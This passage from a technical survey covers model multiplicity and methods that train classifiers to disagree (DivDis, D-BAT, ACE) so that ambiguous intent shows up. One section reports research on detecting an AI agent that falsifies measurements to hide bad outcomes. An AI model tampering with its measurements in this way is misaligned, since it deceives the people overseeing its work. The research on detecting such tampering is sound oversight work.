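D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here in bits. For any weighting w of the models, q is the prediction with the smallest weighted average distance from theirs. The formula uses the weighting that makes this smallest distance as large as possible. The result ranges from 1, when all the models give identical probabilities, to the number of labels, when every label has some model that gives it probability 1.

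For the blue square, the shape rule gives "keep" a probability of 1 and the colour rule gives it 0. The best compromise is ½, which is one bit away from each rule, so the capacity is 2¹ = 2, the maximum for two labels. The models with 0.49 and 0.51 have a capacity of only about 1.0002. Good models of the drop test, which all give ½, have a capacity of exactly 1. Hsu and Calmon prove that, with c possible labels, c models are enough to reach the full capacity for any one case. For a yes-or-no decision on a single case, two well-chosen models can therefore reveal as much disagreement as the full set of good models, if the developer can find those two.

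### Finding the models

Developers can list the whole near-optimal set only for a few simple kinds of model. One is the sparse decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about a case's features, with a penalty for every extra end point. TreeFARMS, an algorithm that Xin and colleagues published in 2022, finds every near-optimal tree up to a chosen depth. But Heile, McTavish and colleagues note in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) that exact methods need time and memory that grow exponentially with the depth of the trees and the number of features. With only 20 features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth 4.

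Their own algorithm, PRAXIS, is faster but isn't guaranteed to find every near-optimal tree. For each question that could come first, a quick heuristic builds a reasonably good tree beneath it and adds up that tree's errors and penalties. If the total exceeds the limit for the near-optimal set, PRAXIS discards the question. Otherwise it repeats the procedure on both branches. It can wrongly discard a question when the heuristic misses a better tree, but in experiments it usually recovered almost the entire set and ran orders of magnitude faster than its competitors. *REALITrees* (2026) also uses near-optimal trees, to choose which examples people should label.

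Even a complete list covers only one class of models, so a list of every good small tree will omit the rule the user has in mind if no small tree can express it. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) builds near-optimal sets that mix several classes, including boosted trees and neural networks. On one of the three tasks it compares in detail, the mixed set contained models that did better on new data than the TreeFARMS trees, and it had a higher Rashomon Capacity.

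Retraining works for any model class. The developer trains the model many times with different seeds, settings or samples of the data and keeps the versions that are accurate enough. Each version requires a full training run, and the method finds only models that training tends to reach.

Dropout sampling creates many models from one trained network by randomly switching off a small share of its units each time. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, drew 5,000 variants of a network at each of ten dropout rates between 1% and 10%. Retraining to get that many models would have taken far too much computation.

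*DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) also starts from one trained network but deliberately searches for disagreement. It inserts layers that rescale and shift the network's internal features, then uses an evolutionary algorithm to look for settings that change the predictions while preserving accuracy. On three image datasets, including one of chest X-rays, this produced about as much diversity as retraining did, with less computation.

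Dropout sampling and DIVERSE probably miss some of the same models, because both explore variations on a single network. If that network sorts by colour and has barely learned to represent shape, switching off a few units is unlikely to turn it into a shape classifier, and rescaling can strengthen only features it already computes. Some researchers instead train networks to disagree from the start, which may produce rules that differ more than those found by varying a single network.

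### Small sets that find most of the disagreement

A developer can find most of the disputed cases without finding most of the near-optimal models. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. They retrained decision trees with different data and settings, and 500 of these trees had an ambiguity score of 0.48. TreeFARMS found more than two million near-optimal trees for the same data, with a score of 0.52, so the 500 trees found about 92% as many disputed cases.

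Heile and colleagues report from earlier work that retraining on bootstrap samples, which are random samples drawn with replacement from the training data, misses many members of the near-optimal set. This need not conflict with the result above, because many of the two million trees probably resemble the hundred copies of rival C and add nothing to the list of disputed cases.

When measuring disagreement, the variety of the models matters more than their number. In another experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues generated points in four clusters, two of which lay in the same place and had opposite labels. Half of all cases fell in this overlap, where accurate models should split evenly, and the other half should produce no conflict. The researchers first trained 10,000 trees on one fixed sample, varying only settings such as depth and the random seed. These trees greatly understated the conflict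 because they behaved much alike even in the overlap. With only 200 trees trained on bootstrap samples, the measured conflict came close to the correct level.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* shows that a larger set of near-optimal models does not necessarily disagree more, for neural networks on images as well as for models on tabular data. Each pool contained 100 networks. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), nearly the whole pool counted as near-optimal even at a low tolerance, yet ambiguity scores mostly stayed below 20%. On CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), fewer networks qualified at low tolerances, but scores reached about 50%.

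These results are encouraging for anyone who can use only a few models, but they may not carry over to cases where the user's intent is unclear. In noisy data, many different trees disagree on the same borderline case, so a sample of 500 will almost certainly include some from each side. A gap in the user's instructions, however, might show up only in one rule that training seldom finds, and a small sample could miss that rule. Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that a conflict ratio of zero may mean only that the set lacks variety.

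### Why accurate models have little room to disagree

The error rate of two classifiers limits how often they can disagree. Suppose each gets a share e of cases wrong. Whenever they give different answers, at least one of them must be wrong. Every disputed case is therefore an error by one model or the other, and together they make at most e + e errors per case, so

share of cases in dispute ≤ 2e.

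Two models that each have an error rate of 2% can disagree on at most 4% of cases, while two with an error rate of 30% can disagree on up to 60%. They reach these limits only if they never make a mistake on the same case.

The bound also limits discrepancy, apart from a small addition for the tolerance, because discrepancy compares two models at a time. The bound does not limit the ambiguity score, which counts disputes across the whole set. Fifty models with an error rate of 2% could each be wrong about a different 2% of cases, which would put every case in dispute. The CIFAR-10 networks were about 86% accurate, so two typical ones could differ on at most about 28% of the pictures, but the ambiguity score for a whole pool reached about 50%.

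Baltz and colleagues used dropout to create variants of a network that predicts from US survey data whether people have stayed in the same home for a year. At dropout rates up to 3%, no variant differed much from the reference model, so discrepancy stayed close to zero. But different variants changed the predictions for different people, so ambiguity ranged from 40% to 100%. If each of 5,000 variants changed the prediction for a random 0.1% of people, more than 99% of people would receive at least one conflicting prediction. A system that asked for clarification whenever any variant disagreed with the reference model would then ask about nearly everyone, whether or not its instructions were clear.

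The 2e bound holds only for cases from the distribution on which the developer measured the error, so it does not cover new kinds of input such as the blue square. Ordinary test sets come from the same source as the training data, and models can disagree on a test case only if at least one of them gets the label wrong. If the labels are clean, accurate models will therefore rarely disagree, even if the user's intent is unsettled. A high ambiguity score on a test set means that the models make errors, which can come from noise, missing information or chance differences in training.

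*Navigating the Rashomon Set*, a 2026 conference paper, supports this reading. It relates the ambiguity score of randomly trained models to their residuals, the gaps between predictions and actual outcomes, and especially to the occurrence of large ones. It also reports that changing the threshold at which a probability becomes a "yes" lowers the score with little loss of accuracy, even though this does not change what the user wants.

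### Predicting who will reoffend

Recidivism prediction, which estimates whether a released prisoner will reoffend, shows how much models can disagree even when the task is perfectly clear. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, using records of more than 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019. Each release was labeled by whether the person returned to prison to serve a new sentence within five years. Singh and Castillo worked with specialists in sentence enforcement to turn the legal definition into an algorithm, which they corrected until its labels fully matched those of the specialists.

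Singh and Castillo then found 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups of prisoners. They tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%. The other 30% or so received conflicting predictions, mostly because their scores lay close to the cut-off between low and high risk.

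A system that asked about every disputed case would have asked about 560 questions. Prison staff could not have answered them by explaining what they wanted, because the missing information was what each person would do over the next five years.

The disagreement was still far below the theoretical maximum. Singh and Castillo extend the bound to the average disagreement between pairs of models in a set of any size. For 78 models with an error rate of 35%, roughly that of the study's basic scoring models, two models could differ on at most about 46% of people on average. The actual average was 9%, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. The models also had to meet fairness requirements, and adverse indicators could only raise a person's score. Singh and Castillo suggest that these restrictions may partly explain why they found less conflict than earlier studies of COMPAS.

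They propose settling disputes by giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In the test, this policy classified 71% of people correctly, compared with 65% for the basic scoring models. It wrongly labelled 28% of those who did not reoffend as likely to do so, down from 43%, but it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, up from 17%. The choice between these errors depends on what people want, so it would be reasonable to ask the authorities. They would need to answer only once, because the answer would apply to all 560 disputed cases.

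### Removing disagreement without asking anyone

If disagreement comes from errors that existing labels can expose, a developer can reduce it without consulting the user. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) tests three ways of doing this, all of which use a validation set of labelled cases held back from training.

1. Outlier correction looks for cases whose labels the good models, on average, confidently contradict. It flips such labels in the training data, replaces them with the models' average prediction in the validation data, and can then retrain the models.
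2. Local patching looks at validation cases similar to a new case. If a model's predictions for them are mostly too high or mostly too low, it shifts the model's prediction for the new case to compensate.
3. Pairwise reconciliation finds the two models that disagree most and checks which one does worse on the validation cases where they differ. It moves that model's predictions towards the true labels and the average of all the models, and keeps the change only if the model's error falls. It then applies the same shift to new cases on which the two models differ in the same direction.

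The experiments used 25 models of several types on each of four datasets. Adult covers income, COMPAS covers reoffending, and the two Folk datasets cover moving to a new home and travel time. The table shows the change in how often two models' predicted probabilities differed by more than 0.05.

| Dataset | Patching alone | Outlier correction and patching | Reconciliation alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
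| Adult | −40% | −27% | −99.7% | −98.8% |
| COMPAS | −19% | −5% | −99.8% | −99.0% |
| Folk Mobility | −21% | −10% | −91% | −88% |
| Folk Travel | −22% | −5% | −96% | −96% |

Reconciliation accounted for most of the reduction in disagreement. Outlier correction alone did not consistently reduce disagreement, and patching alone made predictions slightly less accurate on every dataset. Reconciliation alone changed accuracy by −0.7% to +2.6% compared with averaging the models.

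Reconciliation could therefore remove nearly all of the disagreement on these datasets without anybody explaining what they wanted, and with little effect on accuracy. This is strong evidence that unclear intent was not the main cause of the disagreement. The reconciled predictions may still be wrong, since the method pulls models towards their own average as well as towards the labels. Reconciliation alone shrank the gap between the predictions and the outcomes of similar cases by only 1% to 5%. It also cannot correct a bias that all the models share, as Haghighat and colleagues point out, because such a bias causes no disagreement.

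Reconciliation might also serve as a filter before a system asks questions, though Haghighat and colleagues did not test this. If a shape model and a colour model agree on every validation case, the method finds nothing to correct, and the models still disagree about the blue square. Disagreement that remains after reconciliation would then be a better reason to ask than disagreement in general. But if the two models happen to differ on some noisy validation cases, the method may apply the resulting shift to blue squares as well, and so hide a real gap in the instructions.

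### Abstaining compared with asking

A selective ensemble consists of several models and gives a prediction only when enough of them agree. Otherwise it declines to answer, and the people who run the system can send the case to an expert. This is useful when the disagreement comes from noise, missing knowledge or chance differences in training.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested a related design that uses probabilities as well as votes. Its score is the distance between the models' average probability and ½, minus the average amount each model's prediction changes when the input changes slightly. Cases with a low score go to an expert, who is assumed to be always right.

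In one experiment, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT many times with different seeds to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, and kept 100 near-optimal versions. When the audit relied on one version, it failed to send about 40% of that version's errors to the expert. With three versions it missed about 25% of the errors, and with all 100 about 15%. Most of the improvement came from the first ten models. The threshold was set so that the share of cases sent to the expert could exceed the ensemble's error rate by up to 15 percentage points, which for this task allowed about a third of all pairs. Even a very large ensemble would miss some errors, because models can agree on a wrong answer.

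Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend a similar use of human judgment for systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring and education. The Act requires providers to document accuracy "for specific persons" as well as overall, and Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that conflict ratios are one way to do so. They suggest that providers supply a tool to calculate each person's ratio, and that organisations using the system involve a human whenever the ratio is high. In their experiment with overlapping clusters, the method correctly flagged the half of the cases whose labels were random. A careful official would want to know about those cases, but asking the user for clarification would not help.

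Abstaining also does nothing to clarify the instructions. If a thousand blue squares arrive, a selective ensemble containing both rules abstains on all of them, and an expert has to sort each one. If the expert assumes that shape matters but the user meant colour, every square goes in the wrong place, even though the system worked as designed. A system that asked the user which rule they meant could discard the wrong one after a single answer and sort the remaining squares itself.

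## Experiments with planted misleading features: models trained to disagree

On ordinary datasets, near-optimal models disagree mostly because of noise and chance, and it is hard to tell which disagreements, if any, reflect unclear intent. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a misleading feature that matches the intended one throughout the training data. They then know that a rule based on either feature fits the labels, and they know on which new cases the two rules conflict.

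### Building the datasets

The best-known example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, which a classifier must sort into waterbirds and landbirds. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 240 show a waterbird over land or a landbird over water. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) removed such pictures to make Waterbirds-CC, for "complete correlation". Every waterbird in its training data is over water and every landbird is over land, so a classifier that looks only at the background makes no errors on that data. The target data, unlabelled pictures from the setting where the classifier will work, contain all four combinations of bird and background.

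Other datasets follow the same plan. Lee and colleagues made fully correlated versions of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, by pairing attributes such as an open mouth and lipstick. MNIST-CIFAR joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, and in training a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck. Aligned AI built HappyFaces, in which smiling faces have "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces have "SAD". Its target data include smiling faces marked "SAD". A user might plausibly want either an emotion classifier or a text reader, so HappyFaces is closer to the blue square example than Waterbirds is, because the designers of Waterbirds had already decided that birds matter.

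More training data of the same kind may not settle which rule is right. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) examines methods that compare labelled data from several environments to find features whose link to the label is stable. If the spurious feature relates to the label in the same way in every environment, it can be impossible to identify the stable features, even with unlimited data. Separating the two rules then requires outside information, such as an answer from the user.

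### Why ordinary networks miss the ambiguity

Networks trained separately usually give no sign that a second rule exists. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary networks on three image sets in which an easy feature and a harder one were fully correlated, then tested them on images where only the harder feature gave the right answer. The networks had learned the easy feature, which was the colour in one set and the digit in the other two, and almost nothing about the harder one. In the colour set, every digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in the test, and the networks recognised 12.3% of the test digits, compared with 10% by chance. In the other two sets, they scored 52.9% on digits joined to pictures of clothing and 50.0% on digits joined to vehicles, compared with 50% by chance.

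Training by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, tends to settle on the simplest feature that works. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves mathematically that it occurs in one simplified problem. Retraining often fails to find a second rule because a new random seed does not change which feature is simplest.

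On Waterbirds-CC, an ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, which is its accuracy on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background. Lee and colleagues then used labels from the target data to pick the better of the two networks, but this raised the figure only to 36.0%. They could only choose between the rules the networks had learned, and apparently neither network had learned to rely on the bird.

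Methods designed to counter spurious features did little better. Two of them, JTT and Group DRO, scored 26.5% and 47.1%. They work by giving extra weight to training examples that break the correlation, but Waterbirds-CC has none.

When no feature is much easier to learn than the others, networks may blend them. In an artificial task with three equally predictive inputs, Lee and colleagues found that separately trained networks relied on a roughly equal mix of all three. Such networks also tend to agree with one another, even though the user may not have intended a blend.

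### Three ways to train for disagreement

If retraining finds only one rule, a developer can reward the models for learning another. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all train every model to predict the labels of the training data, and reward the models for disagreeing on the unlabelled target data. The methods differ in how much disagreement they reward and on which cases.

**DivDis**, which takes its name from the title of Lee and colleagues' paper, uses one network with several heads. These are separate final layers that share the rest of the network, so extra heads cost little. It minimises

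Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

CE is the error of head fᵢ on the training labels, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the other terms. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps each head's mix of labels on the target data close to an expected mix, p(y). Without it, a head could become "different" by giving every target picture the same label. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, or how much one head's answer helps to predict the other's:

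I = Σ p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where a and b range over the labels that the two heads might give.

Suppose the target data contain equal numbers of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Two heads that follow the shape rule have a mutual information of 1 bit, the maximum. A shape head and a head that always gives the opposite answer disagree about every object, but their mutual information is also 1 bit, because each head's answer can be predicted from the other's. Lee and colleagues wanted to exclude such pairs, since both heads rely on the same feature. A shape head and a colour head disagree about half the objects and have a mutual information of zero, so DivDis favours them.

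**D-BAT**, Pagliardini and colleagues' method, trains its models in sequence. It first trains an ordinary classifier, which usually learns the easy feature. It then trains another to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first as much as possible. With two labels, the new classifier minimises

CE(h₂) + α × Σ −ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "keep" from the existing and the new classifier, α sets the weight of the penalty, and the sum runs over the target data. The expression in square brackets is the chance that two labels drawn from these probabilities would differ. If both classifiers give a blue square a 0.9 probability of "keep", that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the new classifier gives 0.1 instead, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

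Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Shape and colour predict the label equally well, the existing classifier uses only colour, and the target data are an even mix of cases in which the two features conflict. The classifier that minimises the D-BAT loss then uses only shape.

**ACE** (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) is more selective. It amplifies the small differences that two classifiers already have, where those differences are largest (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*).

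1. For each target case, ACE computes the probability that classifier 1 says "keep" and classifier 2 says "discard", and the probability of the reverse.
2. It picks the k cases with the highest probability of each kind of conflict.
3. It trains the classifiers to be more confident in those conflicting answers and leaves the other target cases alone.
4. It repeats the selection with every batch, and raises k gradually as training goes on.

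If K₁ is the set of cases picked for "keep" against "discard" and K₂ the set picked for the reverse, the added loss is

−(1/k) Σ over K₁ of [ln p₁ + ln(1 − p₂)] − (1/k) Σ over K₂ of [ln(1 − p₁) + ln p₂].

For example, the classifiers might give a blue square "keep" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.45, and a red square 0.95 each. The chance that the first classifier chooses "keep" and the second chooses "discard" is 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 for the blue square and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the red one. ACE therefore pushes the classifiers to disagree on the blue square rather than the red one, whose shape and colour indicate the same label.

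Armstrong and a co-author, Rebecca Gorman, list Aligned AI as their affiliation. The company partly funded the research, and the paper describes the method as "patent pending".

### The mix rate

How well each method works depends on how often the two rules conflict in the target data. Daniels and colleagues call this share the mix rate:

r = P(C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the two concepts, such as shape and colour, and x is a random target case. Suppose the target data consist of 45 red squares, 45 blue circles, 5 blue squares and 5 red circles. The concepts conflict on 10 of the 100 objects, so the mix rate is 0.1.

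D-BAT rewards disagreement on all 100 objects, including the 90 on which the two correct rules agree. DivDis rewards independence, which means disagreement on about 50 objects if each head keeps half of them. The two correct rules have a mutual information of 0.53 bits here, so DivDis penalises the answer it is supposed to find. ACE uses a lower bound on the mix rate, which the designer chooses. With a bound of 0.1, it rewards disagreement on 10 objects, and the two correct rules have no ACE loss.

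Daniels and colleagues prove the general version of this for two concepts. The true pair reaches the lowest possible loss under each method only when the following conditions hold.

| Method | Disagreement rewarded | Mix rate at which the true pair minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Enough to make predictions independent | Exactly the independent rate, which is 0.5 if both labels are equally common |
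| D-BAT | On every target case | Exactly 1 |
| ACE | On the cases most likely to be in conflict | Anything at or above the chosen bound, for each kind of conflict |

This condition is necessary but does not guarantee success. Ordinary training meets it at every mix rate because the true pair fits the training labels perfectly, but a pair of identical background classifiers also fits them perfectly.

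### Finding the hidden rule

On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis raised worst-group accuracy from the ordinary ensemble's 34.8% to 82.4%. Both methods used two models, so most of the gain came from training them to differ. D-BAT had similar success on the datasets where ordinary networks scored close to chance. Its better classifier correctly identified 90.2% of the coloured digits by shape, 94.8% of the clothing and 73.3% of the vehicles. These results are the strongest evidence that a network can learn a hidden rule even when repeated ordinary training doesn't find it.

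Once a model has learned two rival rules, choosing between them takes very few labels. DivDis ranks the target cases by how much the heads' predictions differ, asks for labels on the most disputed ones, and keeps the head that gets the most right. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough to pick the better head. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis with 4 labels outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. DivDis needs fewer labels because it only has to choose between rules it has already learned, while fine-tuning has to teach a network the new rule from the labelled examples.

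Lee and colleagues give a bound that shows why choosing the cases matters. If someone labels randomly chosen target cases, the number of labels that guarantees picking the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ is

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads, a gap of 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 35 labels. If the gap is only 0.1, it rises to about 876. With yes-or-no labels, though, exactly one of two heads is right about any disputed case, so a single correct answer can decide between a perfect head and a spurious one.

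The user does not have to label anything if the system can show what each head relies on. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map of the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, to an ordinary training picture from MNIST-CIFAR. Both heads predicted the same label, but one responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. A user who sees the two heat maps can pick the vehicle head without waiting for a conflicting picture. This is close to asking "Are you sorting by shape or by colour?", but the user has to understand the heat maps.

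DivDis did worse on ordinary CelebA, where the correlation is incomplete, with a worst-group accuracy of only 55.0%. JTT reached 81.1% when tuned with subgroup labels, but only 40.6% when tuned for average accuracy. On the four fully correlated versions of CelebA, DivDis scored between 67% and 86%. These tasks use different attributes, so we can't tell from these figures whether complete correlation made the problem easier or harder.

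Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on a spurious feature that nobody had planted. In a large set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in their chest to treat it, and a classifier can learn to look for the drain. On patients without a drain, ordinary training scored 0.717 and DivDis scored 0.737, where the score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one. DivDis helped, but far less than on the artificial datasets. It was also clear from the start that the doctors wanted to find collapsed lungs.

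### How ACE compares

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six fully correlated datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA, MNIST-CIFAR and a set of sentence pairs. They varied the mix rate of the target data (0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), trained each configuration with three seeds, and measured how well the two classifiers matched the two human concepts.

DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the theory predicts, and both got worse away from those values. ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 outperformed the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. With a bound of 0.5, ACE was best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly below that. Low mix rates matter most because a deployed system would probably meet conflicting cases only occasionally. ACE was the only one of the three methods that could be set up for low mix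 rates, but this depended on choosing the bound well.

The comparison also assumes perfect answers from the user. Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels to match classifiers with concepts, so the results measure whether ACE finds both rules, but not how easily a person could choose between them.

They also tested the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, which includes the 240 training pictures that break the correlation. The figures are percentages, each followed by its spread.

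| Method | Birds, average accuracy | Backgrounds, average accuracy | Birds, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

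ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the spread in the DivDis results, so it may be due to chance. Its lead on backgrounds is much clearer, at 90.7% against 72.9%. This matters for the proposal because a system can offer the user a choice between bird and background only if it has learned both.

Lee and colleagues had reported a higher worst-group accuracy for DivDis on this dataset, 81.0% or 85.6% depending on the tuning. They tuned with the help of labelled target data, which Daniels and colleagues did not, and this may account for part of the gap. A system that has yet to determine what its user wants also lacks such labels.

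### Detecting falsified measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a problem closer to AI oversight. In this problem, people judge an AI agent's work by several measurements, which the agent can tamper with to hide a bad outcome. The task is to tell real successes from faked ones. On trusted examples the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome was good" and "the measurements look good" are fully correlated. About 10% of untrusted examples are false positives, where the measurements look good but the outcome was bad.

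The experiments used small language models and two existing benchmarks, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories. The most accurate method on both was a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements contradict one another. It scored 0.985 and 0.961 on the same kind of scale as the X-ray results. ACE came within about 0.01 of the probe on Diamond in a Vault and clearly beat two simpler baselines on Generated Stories. DivDis also beat the baselines but scored lower than ACE.

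The probe relies on conflicts between measurements, which occur only when the agent falsifies some measurements but not all. ACE ignores these conflicts, so it might still work against an agent whose measurements never conflict. Daniels and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

Training on disagreement succeeded here without any requests for clarification. In these benchmarks the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the outcome must be bad whenever the two classifiers disagree. Daniels and colleagues built this knowledge into the loss by rewarding only one kind of disagreement. If designers know in advance how every disagreement should be resolved, it is better to tell the system than to have it ask.

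### Where the methods fail

The methods need unlabelled target data on which the rules give different answers. As the share of such examples (the mix rate) approaches zero, D-BAT and DivDis both fall to the level of guessing, because the models have nothing useful to disagree about. A robot that meets its first blue square has no such data. It would have to gather cases and retrain, which would delay even urgent decisions. Target data of a slightly different kind can help, but not reliably. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the cars and trucks in D-BAT's target data with frogs, cats and other subjects, its accuracy on cars and trucks fell from 73.3% to 58.0%. The same change to the clothing set lowered its accuracy by only about 6 points.

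Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that moving DivDis or D-BAT away from its best mix rate lowered its accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on MNIST-CIFAR. Changing the strength of the disagreement term or the number of models did not restore the accuracy. They explained this with a two-dimensional task with straight-line boundaries. When the target data contain only conflicting cases, a version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence settles on a line halfway between the spurious and the intended rule. When half the cases are in conflict, D-BAT overshoots the intended rule.

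The choice of network and pretraining also matters. On Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, moving from the best choice to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image classification test, did not predict performance, since the network with the highest ImageNet score did badly throughout.

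The best network also depends on the target data. Benoit and colleagues built a task in which a simple network and a more complex one tended to learn different spurious rules. With one set of target data, D-BAT scored 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with the complex one. With the same training data but different target data, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. D-BAT finds its new rule by training a model to disagree with the first one, so a different first model can lead to a different alternative.

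Training more models did not reliably help. On Waterbirds-CC with the second-best network, going from two models to five left D-BAT's worst-group accuracy at 57.1% and lowered DivDis's slightly, from 49.4% to 48.4%. DivDis did worse still with many more models, up to 64. Extra heads did help Lee and colleagues in a task with four planted features, where each picture combined four smaller ones. But even with four heads, the best accuracy on the hardest feature was 53.4%, barely above guessing, while a network trained directly on that feature reached 68.7%. If the user had meant that feature, the system could not have offered it as an option.

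Training a varied set of models does not guarantee that any of them will be useful. Twenty unlabelled objects can be assigned "keep" or "discard" in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, and a flexible network can fit the training labels while producing almost any of these assignments. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n target cases there can be 2n − 1 models that each disagree with every other on at least half the cases, with none more accurate than guessing. For twenty objects, that is 39 models. The methods succeed only when training already favours features that people care about.

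Models can disagree because of features that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the target photographs come from a new camera with a slightly different tint. A model could learn "sort by colour, but reverse the answer if the picture has the new tint". It would fit every training label and disagree with the colour rule on every target picture. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling training data from target data is easier than learning another feature. Daniels and colleagues say that ACE may also find models that disagree because of unrelated features. A user asked to settle such a disagreement would be choosing between a rule and an arbitrary reversal of it.

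### Disagreement made to order

In these experiments, the researchers already know that an ambiguity exists, but a system deciding whether to ask for clarification has to find out whether there is one. Disagreement helps it do this only if models disagree more often when intent is unclear than when it is clear. Training models to disagree can increase disagreement in both cases, so disagreement between models trained this way is poor evidence of ambiguity.

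In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of five networks to classify ImageNet pictures and rewarded the networks for disagreeing on training pictures they found difficult. On ordinary test pictures, one of these ensembles gave an average of 5.00 different answers per picture, which means all five networks gave different answers for practically every picture. An ordinary ensemble of five gave an average of 1.05. A system that asked a question whenever the diversified networks disagreed would ask about practically every picture.

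A finer measure of disagreement still rose as pictures became more corrupted. For each possible label, Rubinstein and colleagues took the highest probability that any of the five networks gave it, then added these probabilities up. The total was 3.98 on ordinary pictures, 4.16 on slightly corrupted ones and 4.46 on badly corrupted ones. Another ensemble, chosen for detecting unfamiliar categories, gave an average of only 1.36 different answers on ordinary pictures but 4.68 on pictures of plants and animals from outside ImageNet's categories. An increase over the normal level of disagreement can therefore be informative even when the level itself is not, but here it was a sign of damaged or unfamiliar pictures.

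The networks' strongest disagreements on a test set of drawings and other renderings also had mixed causes. On one picture, a hat drawn in comic-book style, the networks split between "cowboy hat" and "comic book", and the user might want either label. On others they split between a great white shark and a killer whale, or between two similar breeds of dog. These disagreements look more like ordinary mistakes, which a better classifier could resolve without asking anyone.

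Lee and colleagues partly answer the objection. They state that DivDis's heads will not become diverse if only one rule fits the training data, because every head must still predict the training labels. They also varied how many pictures in the MNIST-CIFAR training set had conflicting halves. When the training set had the same mix as the target data, so that the labels settled which half mattered, the selected head was about as accurate as an ordinarily trained model, despite the reward for disagreement. The comparison reports only accuracy, so we cannot tell from it whether the heads stopped disagreeing.

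The ordinary Waterbirds experiment suggests that they may not stop. The training data are not really ambiguous, because the labels follow the bird in the 240 pictures with mismatched backgrounds. Yet when ACE trained two classifiers on bird labels alone, with a bound of 0.5, one of them matched the background 90.7% of the time. A pure background rule gets only 5% of the training pictures wrong, so it belongs to the near-optimal set at a tolerance of 0.05. A system that relied on this disagreement would ask whether the user meant the bird or the background, which would be a false alarm unless the user had mislabelled those 240 pictures.

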